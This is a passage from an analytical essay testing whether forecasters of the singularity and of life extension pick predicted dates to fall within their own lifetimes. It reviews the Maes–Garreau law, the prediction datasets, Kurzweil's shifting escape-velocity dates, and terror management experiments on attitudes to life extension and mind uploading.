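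Francis Heylighen, who commented on her essay, finds the psychological explanation plausible but thinks it may be unnecessary. It seems obvious to him that the technological ideas come directly from the religious ones. Tipler is a devout Catholic who eventually said so in print. The case is less clear for humanists such as Moravec and Bostrom, but Heylighen argues that even a firm atheist can't avoid the influence of an idea as widespread as the afterlife. An atheist may also be tempted to reinterpret the afterlife scientifically, so that it no longer draws people to religion.

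Heylighen's evidence is good for Tipler but weak for the others. *The Singularity*, an article in the journal *Cosmos and History*, also offers weak evidence. It traces Kurzweil's ideas to the Christian teaching that humans can become God or like God, and argues that writers like him draw on it "whether wittingly or unwittingly". If the borrowing can be unwitting, a writer's denial doesn't refute the claim, and the claim needs other evidence, such as a record of what the writer read, which Fedorov's Russian followers did leave.

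Gregory Jordan, a transhumanist whom Tirosh-Samuelson discusses, offers the simpler explanation that religion and transhumanism resemble each other because people everywhere have much the same ambitions and longings. On this view, the forecasters needn't have copied religion or been terrified of death. Someone may want to live another fifty years because they enjoy being alive.

These explanations can all be partly true, and each explains some things better than others. Religious inheritance explains the form of the beliefs well, such as why Russians talk about resurrecting everyone's ancestors while Americans talk about backing themselves up. It doesn't explain why people who drop prayer, confession and the Sabbath keep the afterlife, which a wish to go on living easily explains.

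Fear of one's own death doesn't explain everything in these books. Moravec and Kurzweil also expect intelligence to spread through the universe and turn ordinary matter into a thinking machine, which goes far beyond what avoiding death requires. The theologian DeLashmutt (2006), in *A Better Life Through Information Technology?*, reads Moravec, Kurzweil and Tipler as offering a remedy for the finitude of the cosmos as well as of the person. Farman traces the cosmic theme to a 1957 essay in which Julian Huxley described the universe as becoming conscious of itself but did not promise anyone a longer life.

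The forecasters' statements about themselves are better evidence of motive than any of these likenesses. Kurzweil told *Rolling Stone* how technology might bring back his dead father, and Ettinger began developing his ideas about cryonics in a hospital bed. Both men clearly wanted to defeat death, but this doesn't show that the hope produced the belief. The belief could instead have produced the hope, since someone who becomes convinced that computers will be able to restore the dead will naturally start to think about the people they have lost.

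Scholars can't easily tell from texts and interviews whether the hope of avoiding death led people to believe in a singularity or the belief gave them the hope, because both are in place by the time a scholar meets a believer. Finding out would require following people over time, or changing one and measuring the effect on the other, as psychologists try to do when they remind people of death and then measure their beliefs.

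### When the origin of a belief matters

Even if Proudfoot is right that Kurzweil believes in the singularity because he is afraid to die, it would be a genetic fallacy to conclude that there will be no singularity, because that judges the claim by its origin instead of the evidence for it. The astronomer Johannes Kepler favoured a sun-centred universe partly because he saw the sun as an image of God the Father. This was a poor reason, but he was right that the planets orbit the sun. Freud, whose *The Future of an Illusion* Proudfoot cites, called a belief an illusion if a wish was prominent among its causes. He pointed out that an illusion can still be true, as occasionally happens when a poor girl believes that a prince will marry her.

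But motive is relevant when a claim rests on somebody's judgement rather than on evidence that other people can check. The only reason to believe such a claim is that the person is a reliable judge, and a strong wish for one answer makes them less reliable.

An expert's endorsement of a forecast can be weaker evidence if the expert wants the forecast to be true. For example, a listener might give a forecast a 20 per cent chance of being right. An expert would endorse it 90 per cent of the time if it were right and 30 per cent of the time if it were wrong, so an endorsement should raise the listener's estimate to 43 per cent. If the listener then learns that the expert badly wants the forecast to be true and would have endorsed it 90 per cent of the time in either case, the estimate should return to 20 per cent. It shouldn't fall any lower, because the endorsement is then no evidence for or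 against the forecast.

Some of Kurzweil's forecasts extend measured trends, and others rest on his judgement. His motives have no bearing on the price of computing. They matter more for the threshold he chose for 2045, for which he gives no clear reason. They matter most for the medical robots he expects in the 2030s, because no trend line leads to that date and readers are mostly relying on his judgement. This is also why people took an interest when the computer scientist Pattie Maes noticed that colleagues tended to predict uploading would arrive within their own lifetimes.

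Critics also suggest motives other than fear of death. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), an attack on plans for superintelligence, space settlement and much else, the science journalist Adam Becker points to Silicon Valley's money and power. *The penalty of Adams* (Ćirković 2026), a very hostile review by an astronomer who defends transhumanism, quotes Becker's phrase "the leaders of Silicon Valley and their kept futurists". Becker argues that most of humanity's greatest problems are social and that more technology or intelligence is unlikely to solve them. Near the end of the book, he asks what people should hope for if not "an immortal future in space", and answers that he doesn't know.

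Ćirković's main logical complaint is that Becker contradicts himself. If superintelligence is impossible, there is no need for heavy regulation to stop companies from building it, just as nobody needs insurance against vampires. This objection doesn't work. A hunt for vampires can hurt a lot of people although there are no vampires, and Becker can consistently want to restrain companies because of what they do on the way to a goal they will never reach. (He would still have to defend the claim that they will never reach it, which is much harder in 2026 than it was when he wrote.)

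Ćirković then questions Becker's motives, pointing out that a billionaire's foundation supported the book and suggesting that something, perhaps the rise of private spaceflight, "so thoroughly terrified" Becker that he gave up rational discussion. If Becker was unfair to dismiss futurists as paid by the rich, Ćirković's argument is unfair in the same way.

Becker and Ćirković have a better argument about Mars, because engineers can investigate who is right without knowing what either man is afraid of. Becker writes that even if an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs were on its way, a person would be safer on Earth than in a Martian base, because everyone in the base would die once supplies stopped. Ćirković answers that this is true of an early base but that a later one could probably support itself.

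### The charge against the critics

Transhumanists, in turn, offer psychological explanations of why people accept death. Kurzweil calls the belief that death gives meaning to life the "deathist meme". De Grey calls the defence of ageing a "pro-aging trance". He argues that it was sensible to put ageing out of one's mind as long as nobody could do anything about it. In his view, people did this by persuading themselves that ageing was natural or even good, and they now defend those beliefs with arguments they would not accept about any other cause of suffering.

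This is psychologically plausible, since people do tend to talk themselves out of wanting what they can't have. Mareš asked his students what would happen if people became immortal, and most of them answered that mortality is the main motivation for human life and that immortality would lead to stagnation. Their answers may reflect careful thought, or they may repeat an idea that makes death easier to accept. Terror management theory doesn't favour the critics, since it applies to everyone, and a critic who expects to live on in heaven or in the memory of students also has a belief to protect.

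Some critics have a rival promise to defend. DeLashmutt, a Christian theologian, wants to place human technology within God's creative work. William Sims Bainbridge, a sociologist and transhumanist, sees religions and transhumanism as competitors in offering eternal life, and expects religions to try to suppress transhumanism. Tirosh-Samuelson reports that Bainbridge has tried to document that religious people are more critical of human enhancement. If they are, they may be protecting their own hope of eternal life, but they could equally object on moral grounds unrelated to it.

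The reply to Proudfoot's explanation also applies to the counter-charge. Even if every critic of life extension had made peace with death for bad reasons, their arguments about telomeres or clinical trials would be just as strong. Transpolitica's *Denying the Singularity* lists emotional health among the skills people need to think clearly about the future, and describes timescales as an area where rationality is under particular stress. That advice applies to people who expect the singularity soon as well as to those who think it is far away.

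De Grey's trance could explain why people say that a life of 200 years would be boring or selfish. It is a less convincing explanation of why people say that nobody will reach that age soon, because several of those who say this, such as Estep and Olshansky, have spent their careers on ageing and show no sign of being content with it.

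## Predicted dates compared with the forecasters' lifespans

People who accuse the forecasters of choosing dates they hope to live to see usually cite the Maes–Garreau law, which is based on Pattie Maes's observation about her colleagues. The law is easier to test than most claims about motive because it requires only the forecasters' birth years and predicted dates. The tests so far give it little support, but they mostly used forecasts of human-level AI, while Maes looked at forecasts of mind uploading.

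### From a lost chart to a law

In 1993 Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, gave a talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea" at Ars Electronica, a technology and art event in Linz, Austria. Rodney Brooks, who had supervised her as a postdoctoral researcher, attended the talk and described it about ten years later in *Flesh and Machines*. Futility Closet's *Lifeboats for All* (2013) reprints the passage. Maes had looked for everyone who had publicly predicted that minds would be copied into computers. She plotted the date each person gave, along with the year that person would turn seventy. According to Brooks, the two years matched for everyone.

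Almost everything known about this result comes from that one paragraph. *The Maes-Garreau Point* (Kelly, 2007) reports that Maes neither wrote up the talk nor kept the data. The 1993 Ars Electronica catalogue lists a text by her, but its title is "Building Artificial Creatures". So nobody can check how many people she plotted, who they were, or how close a date had to be for Brooks to call it a match. These details matter because a rough match among four people would mean very little compared with a perfect match among twenty.

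Kelly tried to replace the lost data. With a researcher's help, he collected every prediction of the singularity he could find and charted the dates against the forecasters' birth years. Assuming everyone lived to 100, half of the predicted dates fell within the forecaster's lifetime. The chart reduced each forecast to a single year, which misrepresents people who gave a range. It lists 2070 for Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, although he had also given an estimate of five to 500 years.

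Kelly named the law after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed the same hope and thought it applied to other technologies. The "Maes–Garreau point" is the latest date a prediction can come true in the lifetime of the person who made it. Under the law, favourable predictions about future technology mostly fall before that point.

### Two readings, and three lifespans

Kelly formally states a weak form of the law, the within-lifetime reading, in which the predicted date only has to fall before the forecaster's expected death. Brooks's story suggests a stronger form, the end-of-life reading, in which the date falls close to the expected death. Kelly's essay also contains this stronger form, since it describes the forecasters' dates as clustering "right before the years they were expected to die".

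The same forecast can fit one form but not the other. If a 40-year-old expects mind uploading in ten years, the date falls well within their lifetime but decades before its end. It isn't obvious why a wish to survive should produce the end-of-life pattern, since someone who believed what they wanted to believe would predict the technology for next year. The best explanation is probably that the forecaster suspects the technology is a long way off and brings the date forward only as far as survival requires.

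Whether a forecast fits the law also depends on how long the forecaster is assumed to live. Brooks describes a comparison with age 70, a later analysis used 80, and Kelly used 100. A 45-year-old who predicts a singularity in 40 years will be 85 on the predicted date, so the forecast fits the law only under Kelly's assumption. That assumption makes forecasts more likely to fit, but half of Kelly's forecasters still named a date they wouldn't live to see.

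Forecasters who believe in life extension are harder to test, because they expect to live longer than other people. Someone who thinks medicine will soon reach longevity escape velocity could name almost any later date and still expect to be alive. A test has to use ordinary life expectancy for these forecasters, because otherwise almost no forecast of theirs could count against the law.

Kelly suggested that change now seems so fast that people can't picture the world after they die, so they place whatever they can picture within their own lifetimes. This explanation of the pattern doesn't involve fear of death. He also listed other events that people expected around 2040, by which time most baby boomers would be dead, such as China's economy overtaking America's and the world's population peaking. Kelly saw these forecasts as more support for the law, but they are poor support for the idea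 that forecasters want to be rescued, because neither event would save anyone from death. If such forecasts cluster around the same year, the cause is more likely to be something ordinary, such as a liking for round numbers about thirty years ahead.

Kelly also quotes Maes on why all the colleagues who counted on being uploaded were men. She suggested that women may feel less need to live on in silicon because pregnancy and birth already give them a more physical experience of making a copy of themselves. This is hard to test with a group drawn from a mostly male field.

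### Ninety-five predictions

The first proper test used a database that the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had paid two researchers to assemble. It held 257 statements made about AI since 1950, and 95 of them gave some kind of date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, reduced each of these 95 predictions to one year. If a forecaster gave a range, Armstrong took the midpoint. If they predicted only superintelligence, or only a machine somewhat below human level, he used that date unchanged.

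The forecaster's lifespan could be estimated for 55 of the predictions. Only 12 of these (22 per cent) put human-level AI within five years before or after the forecaster's expected death. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the data did not support the end-of-life reading of the law.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found better evidence for a habit of predicting AI in about 20 years than for the Maes–Garreau law, which says that forecasters choose dates just within their own lifetimes. More than a third of the 95 predictions they studied put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, and the 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. One explanation they discuss is that a date about 20 years away makes the forecaster's work sound important, while nobody can prove the forecast wrong until the forecaster's career is over. This doesn't fit everyone, because a researcher who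 says "in 20 years" at 35 will still be working when the date arrives. Whatever its cause, the habit is a rival explanation to the Maes–Garreau law, because forecasters who have it count from the present regardless of their age.

Sotala separately tested whether the predicted dates fell within the forecasters' lifetimes, and posted the results under Armstrong's first report on the data, the blog post *AI timeline predictions* (2012). He assumed that everyone would live to 80. Of 65 predictions, 31 fell within the forecaster's lifetime. When he counted only each person's earliest prediction, 19 of 46 did.

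These counts are slightly biased against the law. When a forecaster's age wasn't recorded, Sotala included the prediction only if the date was so late that the forecaster would obviously be dead, so these cases could only add to the "not within the lifetime" count. He also listed the gap in years between predicted AI and expected death for 37 people, using one prediction from each. This list shows the pattern better than the totals do.

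| AI arrives | Forecasters |
|---|---|
| More than 30 years before expected death | 3 |
| 21–30 years before | 3 |
| 11–20 years before | 3 |
| 0–10 years before | 9 |
| 1–10 years after | 5 |
| 11–20 years after | 4 |
| 21–30 years after | 1 |
| More than 30 years after | 9 |

Eighteen of the 37 forecasters expected AI by the time they died and 19 expected it later, so about half the forecasts fit the idea that people predict AI within their own lifetimes. Six of the 37 (16 per cent) gave dates within five years of their expected death. This figure is probably lower in this list because the list leaves out repeated predictions by the same people.

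The gaps look roughly evenly distributed by eye, as Sotala thought, but nine forecasts fall in the last ten years of life and only three in each of the decades before. This is the best evidence of the end-of-life pattern in the dataset, though it is weak, because forecasts would cluster somewhere near this point even if the wish to survive had no influence on them. If a typical forecaster is about 50 and predicts a date 25 years away, that date arrives at about age 75, five years before Sotala assumed the forecaster would die.

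### How many would fit by chance

The percentage of forecasters who expect AI within their lifetimes can't confirm or refute the law without knowing what it would be if forecasters ignored their own ages. A 40-year-old who predicts AI in 20 years can expect to live to see it, whether they are terrified of death, indifferent to it, or repeating what colleagues think. If everybody said "in 20 years", every forecaster under 60 would expect to live to see it.

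Shuffling the data gives the missing comparison. Suppose five forecasters aged 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 all expect to live to 80, and each predicts uploading for the year they turn 80. Their waits are then 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 years. Reassigning those waits at random, one to each person, removes any connection between wait and age.

| Age | Years left | Own forecast | Chance that a dealt wait falls within their life |
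|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 | In 50 years | 100% |
| 40 | 40 | In 40 years | 80% |
| 50 | 30 | In 30 years | 60% |
| 60 | 20 | In 20 years | 40% |
| 70 | 10 | In 10 years | 20% |

On average, three of the five will still live to see the date on their card. A chart showing that 60 per cent of these forecasters expected uploading within their lifetimes would therefore be no evidence for the law. Each person also has a one in five chance of drawing the card that matches their remaining years exactly, so on average one of the five would fit the end-of-life reading by luck. The similarity to Armstrong and Sotala's 22 per cent is a coincidence. But only one of the 120 possible deals gives every person a date they will live to see, and in that deal every date matches exactly. If Maes really found a perfect match, shuffling the dates would have shown that it was no accident, even with five people.

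With real data, one would repeat the shuffle thousands of times and count how often the shuffled data contained at least as many matches as the actual forecasts. The waits should be shuffled rather than the calendar years, because the database runs from the 1950s to 2012 and shuffling calendar years could leave someone who wrote in 2005 predicting AI for 1985.

In 2012, a reader of Armstrong's post asked for this comparison. Sotala replied that the real rate looked roughly like what chance would give, but he was judging from a scatter plot. He also noticed that younger people were more likely to expect AI within their lifetimes. That would be true under either explanation, since younger people have more years left.

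### Age and waiting time

A later comparison by AI Impacts avoids most of the baseline problem. If forecasters tied AI to their own deaths, each extra year of age would shorten their predicted wait by about a year, and age and waiting time would have a strong negative correlation. The correlation would be near zero if they all said "about 20 years" regardless of age. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives a correlation of −0.017, so older people expected AI only negligibly sooner. The waiting time was also only weakly correlated (0.13) with the year of the prediction, as one would expect if forecasters in every decade tended to predict similar waits.

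AI Impacts had first cleaned the database by removing duplicates, the results of large surveys, predictions that weren't really about general AI, and repeated predictions by one person within ten years. It also added some predictions that the original researchers had missed. The final set had 65 predictions.

The near-zero correlation is good evidence that most forecasters didn't choose dates to suit their lifespans, but it doesn't rule out that some did. With 65 predictions, chance could hide a true correlation of about −0.26. A few forecasts that put AI centuries away can also obscure a correlation like this one. If one forecaster in five chose a date to suit their lifespan and the rest ignored their age, the effect would hardly show in the overall correlation.

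The spreadsheet error that Grace found in 2016 affects a different result, Armstrong and Sotala's claim that experts and non-experts make similar forecasts. The database had no column for expertise, and they had used one that recorded how each person arrived at a prediction. One of its eight possible entries was "expert authority", which seems to have covered both experts who gave no reasons and amateurs who relied on experts. Kurzweil, Moravec, Good and Brooks all appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups.

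Armstrong then regrouped the forecasters by occupation. Fifty-four per cent of AGI researchers predicted AI in 10 to 25 years, compared with 47 per cent of futurists, 27 per cent of other AI researchers and 13 per cent of everyone else. The groups are small, but the differences are large enough that the original claim looks wrong. The mistake doesn't affect the comparison with lifespans, which didn't use the column.

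A defender of the law could cite the corrected figures, since futurists and AGI researchers are the people most likely to look forward to the technology. But members of these groups select themselves, as survey respondents do, and people who expect AI late have less reason to announce a date. A reader of Armstrong's post suggested separating people who chose to make a public prediction from those who answered a survey. AI Impacts later compared seven surveys with public statements by similar people. In about half the comparisons the survey gave a later date, and the difference was on the order of a decade.

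This kind of selection can produce the within-lifetime pattern without any wishful thinking. Suppose ten researchers honestly expect uploading at dates ranging from 2040 to 2300. Those who expect it in 2040 or 2060 write books and give talks because it seems urgent to them, while the one who expects it in 2300 works on something else. Somebody who later collects public predictions will find mostly dates that the forecasters could live to see.

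### Human-level AI does not save anyone by itself

The biggest weakness of these tests is that they used forecasts of human-level AI, while Maes looked at predictions of uploading and Kelly at predictions of the singularity. Human-level AI would not in itself keep anyone alive. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* makes this point. If people shift their dates because they want to avoid death, the effect should be much stronger for events that might save them fairly directly. The law could therefore hold for uploading even if it doesn't hold for human-level AI.

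This is right in general but less convincing for the people Maes had in mind. According to Kelly, they all thought the first superhuman AI could be persuaded to develop uploading immediately, so they only had to live until it was built. Someone who believes this has nearly as much reason to want an early date for AI as for uploading. Kurzweil's plan also depends on AI. If the database contained only people like these, its results would be strong evidence against the law. But it also includes many forecasters who never connected AI with their own survival, whose predictions could hide an effect among those who did.

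The few forecasts that concern survival directly don't settle the matter. Only seven Extropians estimated in 1995 when people would have indefinite lifespans, which is too few to draw a conclusion from. De Grey's range for effective anti-ageing treatments, 2029 to 2104, begins when he is about 66 and ends when he would be 141. The neuroscientists surveyed in 2024 gave a median date of 2125 for the first emulation of a human brain, by which time practically all of them will be dead. They presumably want to live about as much as other people do, so the wish to live doesn't by itself produce a date within the forecaster's lifetime. A supporter of the law can answer that it applies only to people who are counting on uploading, and most neuroscientists aren't.

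A better test would be to ask the same people about two technologies that seem equally distant, only one of which could save them from death, such as mind uploading and a self-sufficient city on Mars. If the wish to survive leads forecasters to predict earlier dates, older people should give earlier dates than younger people for uploading but not for Mars. If older people gave earlier dates for both, the cause would have to be something else, such as a different view of how fast technology advances. The test would need a few hundred people, chosen without regard to whether they had published a predicted date.

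### Kurzweil's successive dates

Kurzweil has forecast escape velocity for long enough that his dates can be compared with each other as well as with his lifespan. He was born in February 1948, and his stated goal, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Could AI extend your life indefinitely?* (2025), is not to die at all.

| Forecast made in | His age | Date for escape velocity | His age on that date | Years ahead |
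|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 53 | By 2011 | 63 | 10 |
| 2008 | 60 | By 2023 | 75 | 15 |
| 2016 | 68 | About 2029 | 81 | 13 |
| 2024 | 76 | 2029 | 81 | 5 |
| 2025 | 77 | About 2032 | 84 | 7 |
| 2026 | 78 | 2032 | 84 | 6 |

Kurzweil's 2001 forecast, from his essay on accelerating returns, is about life expectancy in general, while the later ones are about the years a living person has left. In 2008 he told EarthSky that medicine would pass escape velocity "within 15 years". In 2016 GeekWire quoted him as expecting to reach that point around 2029. The Greek newspaper Ta Nea reports that he gave 2029 again in a March 2024 interview with an investment firm, and he gave the same year on StarTalk's *Could We Someday Live Forever?*.

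By March 2025, he had moved the date later, telling an audience in Barcelona that escape velocity would come "by around 2032", according to a transcript in *Ray Kurzweil*, a collection of his recent talks and interviews. He gave roughly the same year in the lecture described in MIT SHASS's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress*. In the summer of 2026, The News International's *Will aging end by 2032?* (2026) and Gefen's *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* (2026) both presented 2032 as a bold new prediction, although it was more than a year old by then.

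According to *Life Extension* (2005), a summary from the American radio programme Coast to Coast AM, Kurzweil expected the human lifespan to exceed 100 years by 2019 and reach about 120 by 2029. This rise of up to two years per year also implied escape velocity sometime in the 2020s, when he would be in his seventies or just past 80. The same summary includes a forecast that by 2099, when he would be 151, "life expectancy" would no longer be a meaningful term for intelligent beings.

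All six dates in the table fit the within-lifetime reading, and they fit the end-of-life reading better as Kurzweil gets older. In 2001 a man of his age could expect to live to nearly 80, so a date when he would be 63 was far too early to fit the end-of-life reading. An American man of 78 can typically expect to live about nine more years. For Kurzweil that means until about 2035, three years after his current date.

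This is less suspicious than it looks, because Kurzweil has always forecast escape velocity 5 to 15 years ahead, and his dates have come close to his expected death largely because he has grown older. Many other forecasts would also have fitted. If a date counts as "close to death" when it falls within five years of 2035, every date from 2030 to 2040 qualifies. In 2026, an optimist of 78 who expects a breakthrough in five to ten years will therefore fit the end-of-life reading almost automatically, though the same optimist would not have fitted it at 40.

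Over 25 years of forecasting, his predicted date for escape velocity moved 21 years later. Two of the dates passed without it, and each time he had a new one. A wish to live to see it could explain this, since abandoning the forecast would have meant losing that hope. So could ordinary overconfidence about medicine, where his forecasts have done badly. He has also been overconfident about carbon nanotube computers, which he isn't thought to need in order to survive.

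Other parts of the record fit the wish less well. He kept 2029 for at least eight years while it came closer, which somebody who always says "in 10 or 15 years" would not have done. He then moved it later at the age of 77, when three years make a considerable difference to his own chances. In Barcelona he gave no reason for the change, but it makes his forecasts more consistent. He still expects human-level AI in 2029 and relies on AI to produce the treatments, so the treatments ought to come afterwards. (The change is also small. In 2024 he sometimes gave a range of 2029 to 2035, which includes both years.)

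Kurzweil's date for the singularity has stayed at 2045 since 2005. He would be 97 by then, about ten years past his ordinary life expectancy. In an interview in October 2024, Peter Diamandis, who co-founded Singularity University with him, asked why the singularity should be so far away when AI was doubling in power every few months. Diamandis was giving him a friendly opening to name an earlier year, but Kurzweil kept to 2045. However, his "bridges" are meant to keep people alive until then, so the date that matters for his own survival is the one for escape velocity. He has always put that date early enough that he could expect to live to see it.

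Kurzweil's case alone can't establish the Maes–Garreau law. He is the forecaster most people think of, partly because his dates fit the law so neatly, so using him to test it biases the result in its favor. His case does show that one person can openly want to live forever, keep predicting that the means will arrive while he can still use them, and continue after earlier dates have passed. It doesn't show whether he would have given different dates if he had been born in 1978.

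His later forecasts could help show whether the wish to survive explains his dates. As 2032 approaches, he may find that the treatments are not ready and have to postpone the date again. If he postponed it by three or four years, he would still have a fair chance of being alive then. But if the evidence pointed to 2050, when he would be 102, and he said so, the wish to survive would be a poor explanation of his forecast.

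## Psychological studies of death and belief in these technologies

Comparing dates with lifespans can reveal a pattern but not its cause. Psychologists can test causes more directly by reminding some people that they will die and comparing their attitudes with those of people who weren't reminded. A few teams have done this with life extension, and others have asked whether people who fear death are keener on mind uploading. Their results suggest that thinking about death makes these technologies somewhat more attractive, at least to people who aren't religious. But the method has failed several large tests, and the experiments measured whether people approve of the technologies, not when they expect them to arrive.

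### How the experiments work

Terror management theory, which Proudfoot uses to explain belief in the singularity, assumes that people would find the certainty of death unbearable without a psychological defence. *Effects of Mindful Practices on Terror of Mortality* (Anālayo, Medvedev and colleagues, 2022) describes two such defences. One is a cultural worldview, a set of shared beliefs that makes the world seem orderly and lasting. The other is self-esteem, the sense of living up to those beliefs. If people cope with death this way, reminding them of it should make them defend their worldview more strongly.

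A typical mortality salience experiment tests this in three steps:

1. Researchers divide the participants at random. Some write about the emotions that the thought of their own death arouses and about what will happen to them as they die. The others write about something unpleasant but harmless, usually dental pain.
2. Everyone spends a few minutes on an unrelated task, such as reading a neutral story.
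3. Everyone makes a judgement that is supposed to show how strongly they defend their worldview.

In the last step, researchers have often asked participants how much bail a court should set for an arrested prostitute, or asked American participants to rate the writer of an essay that criticises the United States. If participants who wrote about death set higher bail or dislike the writer more than the other participants do, researchers call the difference worldview defence.

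The delay in the middle is part of the theory. People supposedly push thoughts of death out of their minds at first, but after two to six minutes they can no longer do so, and the thoughts start to affect their judgements (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023, *Not so terrifying after all?*).

### Death reminders and life extension

*Mortality salience, religiosity, and indefinite life extension* (Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues, 2018) used this method to study attitudes to living indefinitely through medicine. The study reminded some participants of death, and gave some an essay arguing that indefinite life extension was plausible. Among less religious participants, either the reminder or the essay increased support for life extension and reduced belief in an afterlife. The statistical analysis suggested that they supported life extension more because they believed in an afterlife less.

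The death reminder had the effect that Proudfoot's explanation requires. People who had just thought about dying became more favourable towards a technology that might prevent it. However, the essay had the same effect by making life extension seem possible. In that case the belief came first and produced the wish, which is the reverse of what critics say happened to the forecasters.

It is also odd that a death reminder weakened belief in an afterlife, because that belief is a very old defence against the fear of death. A supporter of the theory can answer that less religious people defend their secular worldview by rejecting an afterlife. That is reasonable, but the theory would have explained a rise in belief even more easily.

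*Natural, But Not Supernatural, Literal Immortality Affirmation Attenuates Mortality Salience Effects* (Vail, Soenke and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments on atheists. In one, 382 atheists received material that either supported or denied an afterlife, then a reminder of death or a neutral topic, and then a chance to defend their secular worldview. In another, 360 atheists received material supporting either an afterlife or indefinite life extension through medicine. A reminder of death made those who received the afterlife material more defensive of their worldview, but not those who received the life-extension material.

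Vail and colleagues' result suggests that a medical promise of immortality can calm atheists in a way that a religious one can't, which supports the idea that technology can take over a psychological role of religion. But the experimenters supplied the promise, so the result doesn't show whether the need for comfort would have led participants to believe it.

In a later experiment, Helm, Lifshin and colleagues (2022, *Will Life Extension Affect Our Social Judgments?*) made indefinite life extension seem plausible to some participants and implausible to others. Those given reason to think it plausible chose harsher punishments for people who broke social rules. Terror management researchers normally count harsher punishment as a defence against the fear of death, as in the bail task. Life extension therefore appears to have produced a defensive reaction in this experiment, although it removed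 one in the earlier experiment.

Both results could be true. Someone who might live for centuries has more to lose from a violent neighbour and so could want harsher punishment. In that case, harshness isn't a reliable sign that a person is coping with the fear of death, and many of the theory's experiments depend on treating it as one.

### Fear of death and approval of uploading

Other psychologists have measured people's fear of death, without trying to change it, and compared it with their attitudes to mind uploading. *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies with a total of 952 people. Participants read a story, based on a scenario by Moravec, about a scientist who lets tiny machines replace his neurons one by one and copy their functions to a computer. In the main version, his body goes limp and he wakes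 up inside the computer. Participants then judged whether he had acted rightly.

Only one of the four studies measured fear of death, in 221 visitors to a public library in Espoo, Finland. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of death anxiety went with 0.15 points more approval, also out of seven. People at the top of the anxiety scale would therefore approve about 0.9 points more than people at the bottom. The confidence interval for the 0.15 ran from 0.01 to 0.29, so the link was only just distinguishable from zero. It was no longer statistically significant when Laakasuo and colleagues controlled for how easily people feel disgust.

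Interest in science fiction was a better predictor. In the same analysis, each additional point of interest was associated with 0.26 points more approval, and the link appeared in all four studies. This fits the view that people pick up the hope of uploading from their culture, as Legg picked up his early views on AI from Kurzweil's book. Science fiction could still appeal most to people who fear death, but the studies provide no evidence of that.

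Older participants tended to approve of uploading less than younger ones, the opposite of what one would expect if people wanted it more as death came closer. This is only weak evidence against the fear of death as a motive, because older and younger participants grew up with different films, and the age difference shrank or disappeared in analyses that included moral attitudes.

Laakasuo and colleagues also report that people who condemned suicide were more accepting of uploading, and conclude that most people see uploading as a way of extending life rather than ending it. This is doubtful because they describe high scores on their suicide scale as approval of suicide. The positive link they found between those scores and acceptance of uploading may therefore mean that people who accept suicide also accept uploading.

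In *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues (2023) presented a similar story to 1,007 native English speakers online. Approval was highest among people who thought the soul or conscious personality ends at death, averaging 4.58 out of 7, compared with 4.21 among people who were unsure and 3.91 among people who believed in some kind of afterlife. The differences are small, and all three averages lie within 0.6 points of the middle of the scale.

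People who felt that their lives mattered in the grand scheme of things also approved of uploading slightly less, with a correlation of −0.19. They may expect to leave something behind and so have less need to live on in a computer, which would fit terror management theory well. But the researchers didn't include fear of death in this analysis, and they offer other explanations. For example, believers may see uploading as a kind of suicide or as taking a decision that belongs to God. The researchers call the analysis exploratory because they had collected the data for another study and had not registered these questions in advance.

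In the story, the procedure also works, since the scientist wakes up in the computer. A participant can approve of what he did and still think that nobody will ever manage it.

Fear of death doesn't seem to make most people want a very long life. Rupprecht, Martin and Lang (2021), in *Aging-related fears and their associations with ideal life expectancy*, asked two groups of German adults to what age they would like to live. In the larger group, of 1,056 people, the average answer was 87.6 years, and only eight people gave an age above 125. Fear of death and desired age were almost uncorrelated (0.05). After the researchers adjusted for health, life satisfaction and other factors, each additional point on a seven-point scale of fear was associated with wanting to live about four months longer. At that rate, the most frightened people would want to live about two years longer than the least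 frightened.

The researchers had asked for realistic answers, which discouraged extreme ones such as 1,000. They also asked about life as it is now, when very old people are often ill or lonely, while someone who expects medicine to reverse ageing is imagining a different kind of old age. Even so, the result counts against the idea that fear of death is enough to make someone a transhumanist, because many people fear death and want to live to about 90.

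*Women Want the Heavens, Men Want the Earth* (Lifshin, Helm and colleagues, 2019) reports four studies with 5,000 students, in which men supported indefinite life extension more than women did, while belief in an afterlife was stronger among women. Religiosity explained only part of the difference in support. The difference fits Maes's observation that the colleagues who counted on uploading were all men, but the studies didn't test her suggestion that childbirth is the reason.

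### Whether the method can be trusted

For a long time, the evidence for terror management theory looked very strong. A 2010 meta-analysis of 277 experiments from 164 studies found an average correlation of 0.35 between reminders of death and the predicted reactions. This equals a difference of about 0.75 standard deviations between people who were reminded of death and people who were not, which is large for social psychology.

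The biggest attempt to repeat the basic result was Klein, Cook and colleagues' *Many Labs 4* (2022), in which 21 laboratories repeated a classic 1994 experiment with more than 2,000 participants. Researchers often suspect that a failed replication of their work was done wrong, so the project compared procedures that the replicators designed themselves with one developed on the original researchers' advice. Across all the procedures, the overall effect was 0.07 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17.

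This rules out an effect close to the old average for that experiment, at least under the conditions of the test. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* describes a reanalysis under many reasonable combinations of choices about whom to include and what to assume. Most combinations gave evidence against the effect.

Treger and colleagues set out to build on the theory, but couldn't reproduce its basic effect in five studies. In one study, people who wrote about death set an average bail of $383 and the others set $328, but the difference could easily have been chance. In the next study, the averages were $244 and $321, the opposite of the predicted pattern. When they pooled all five studies, the effect did not differ significantly from zero. They suggest that online recruitment or changes in society may explain the results. Americans may well react differently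 to an anti-American essay now than they did in the 1990s.

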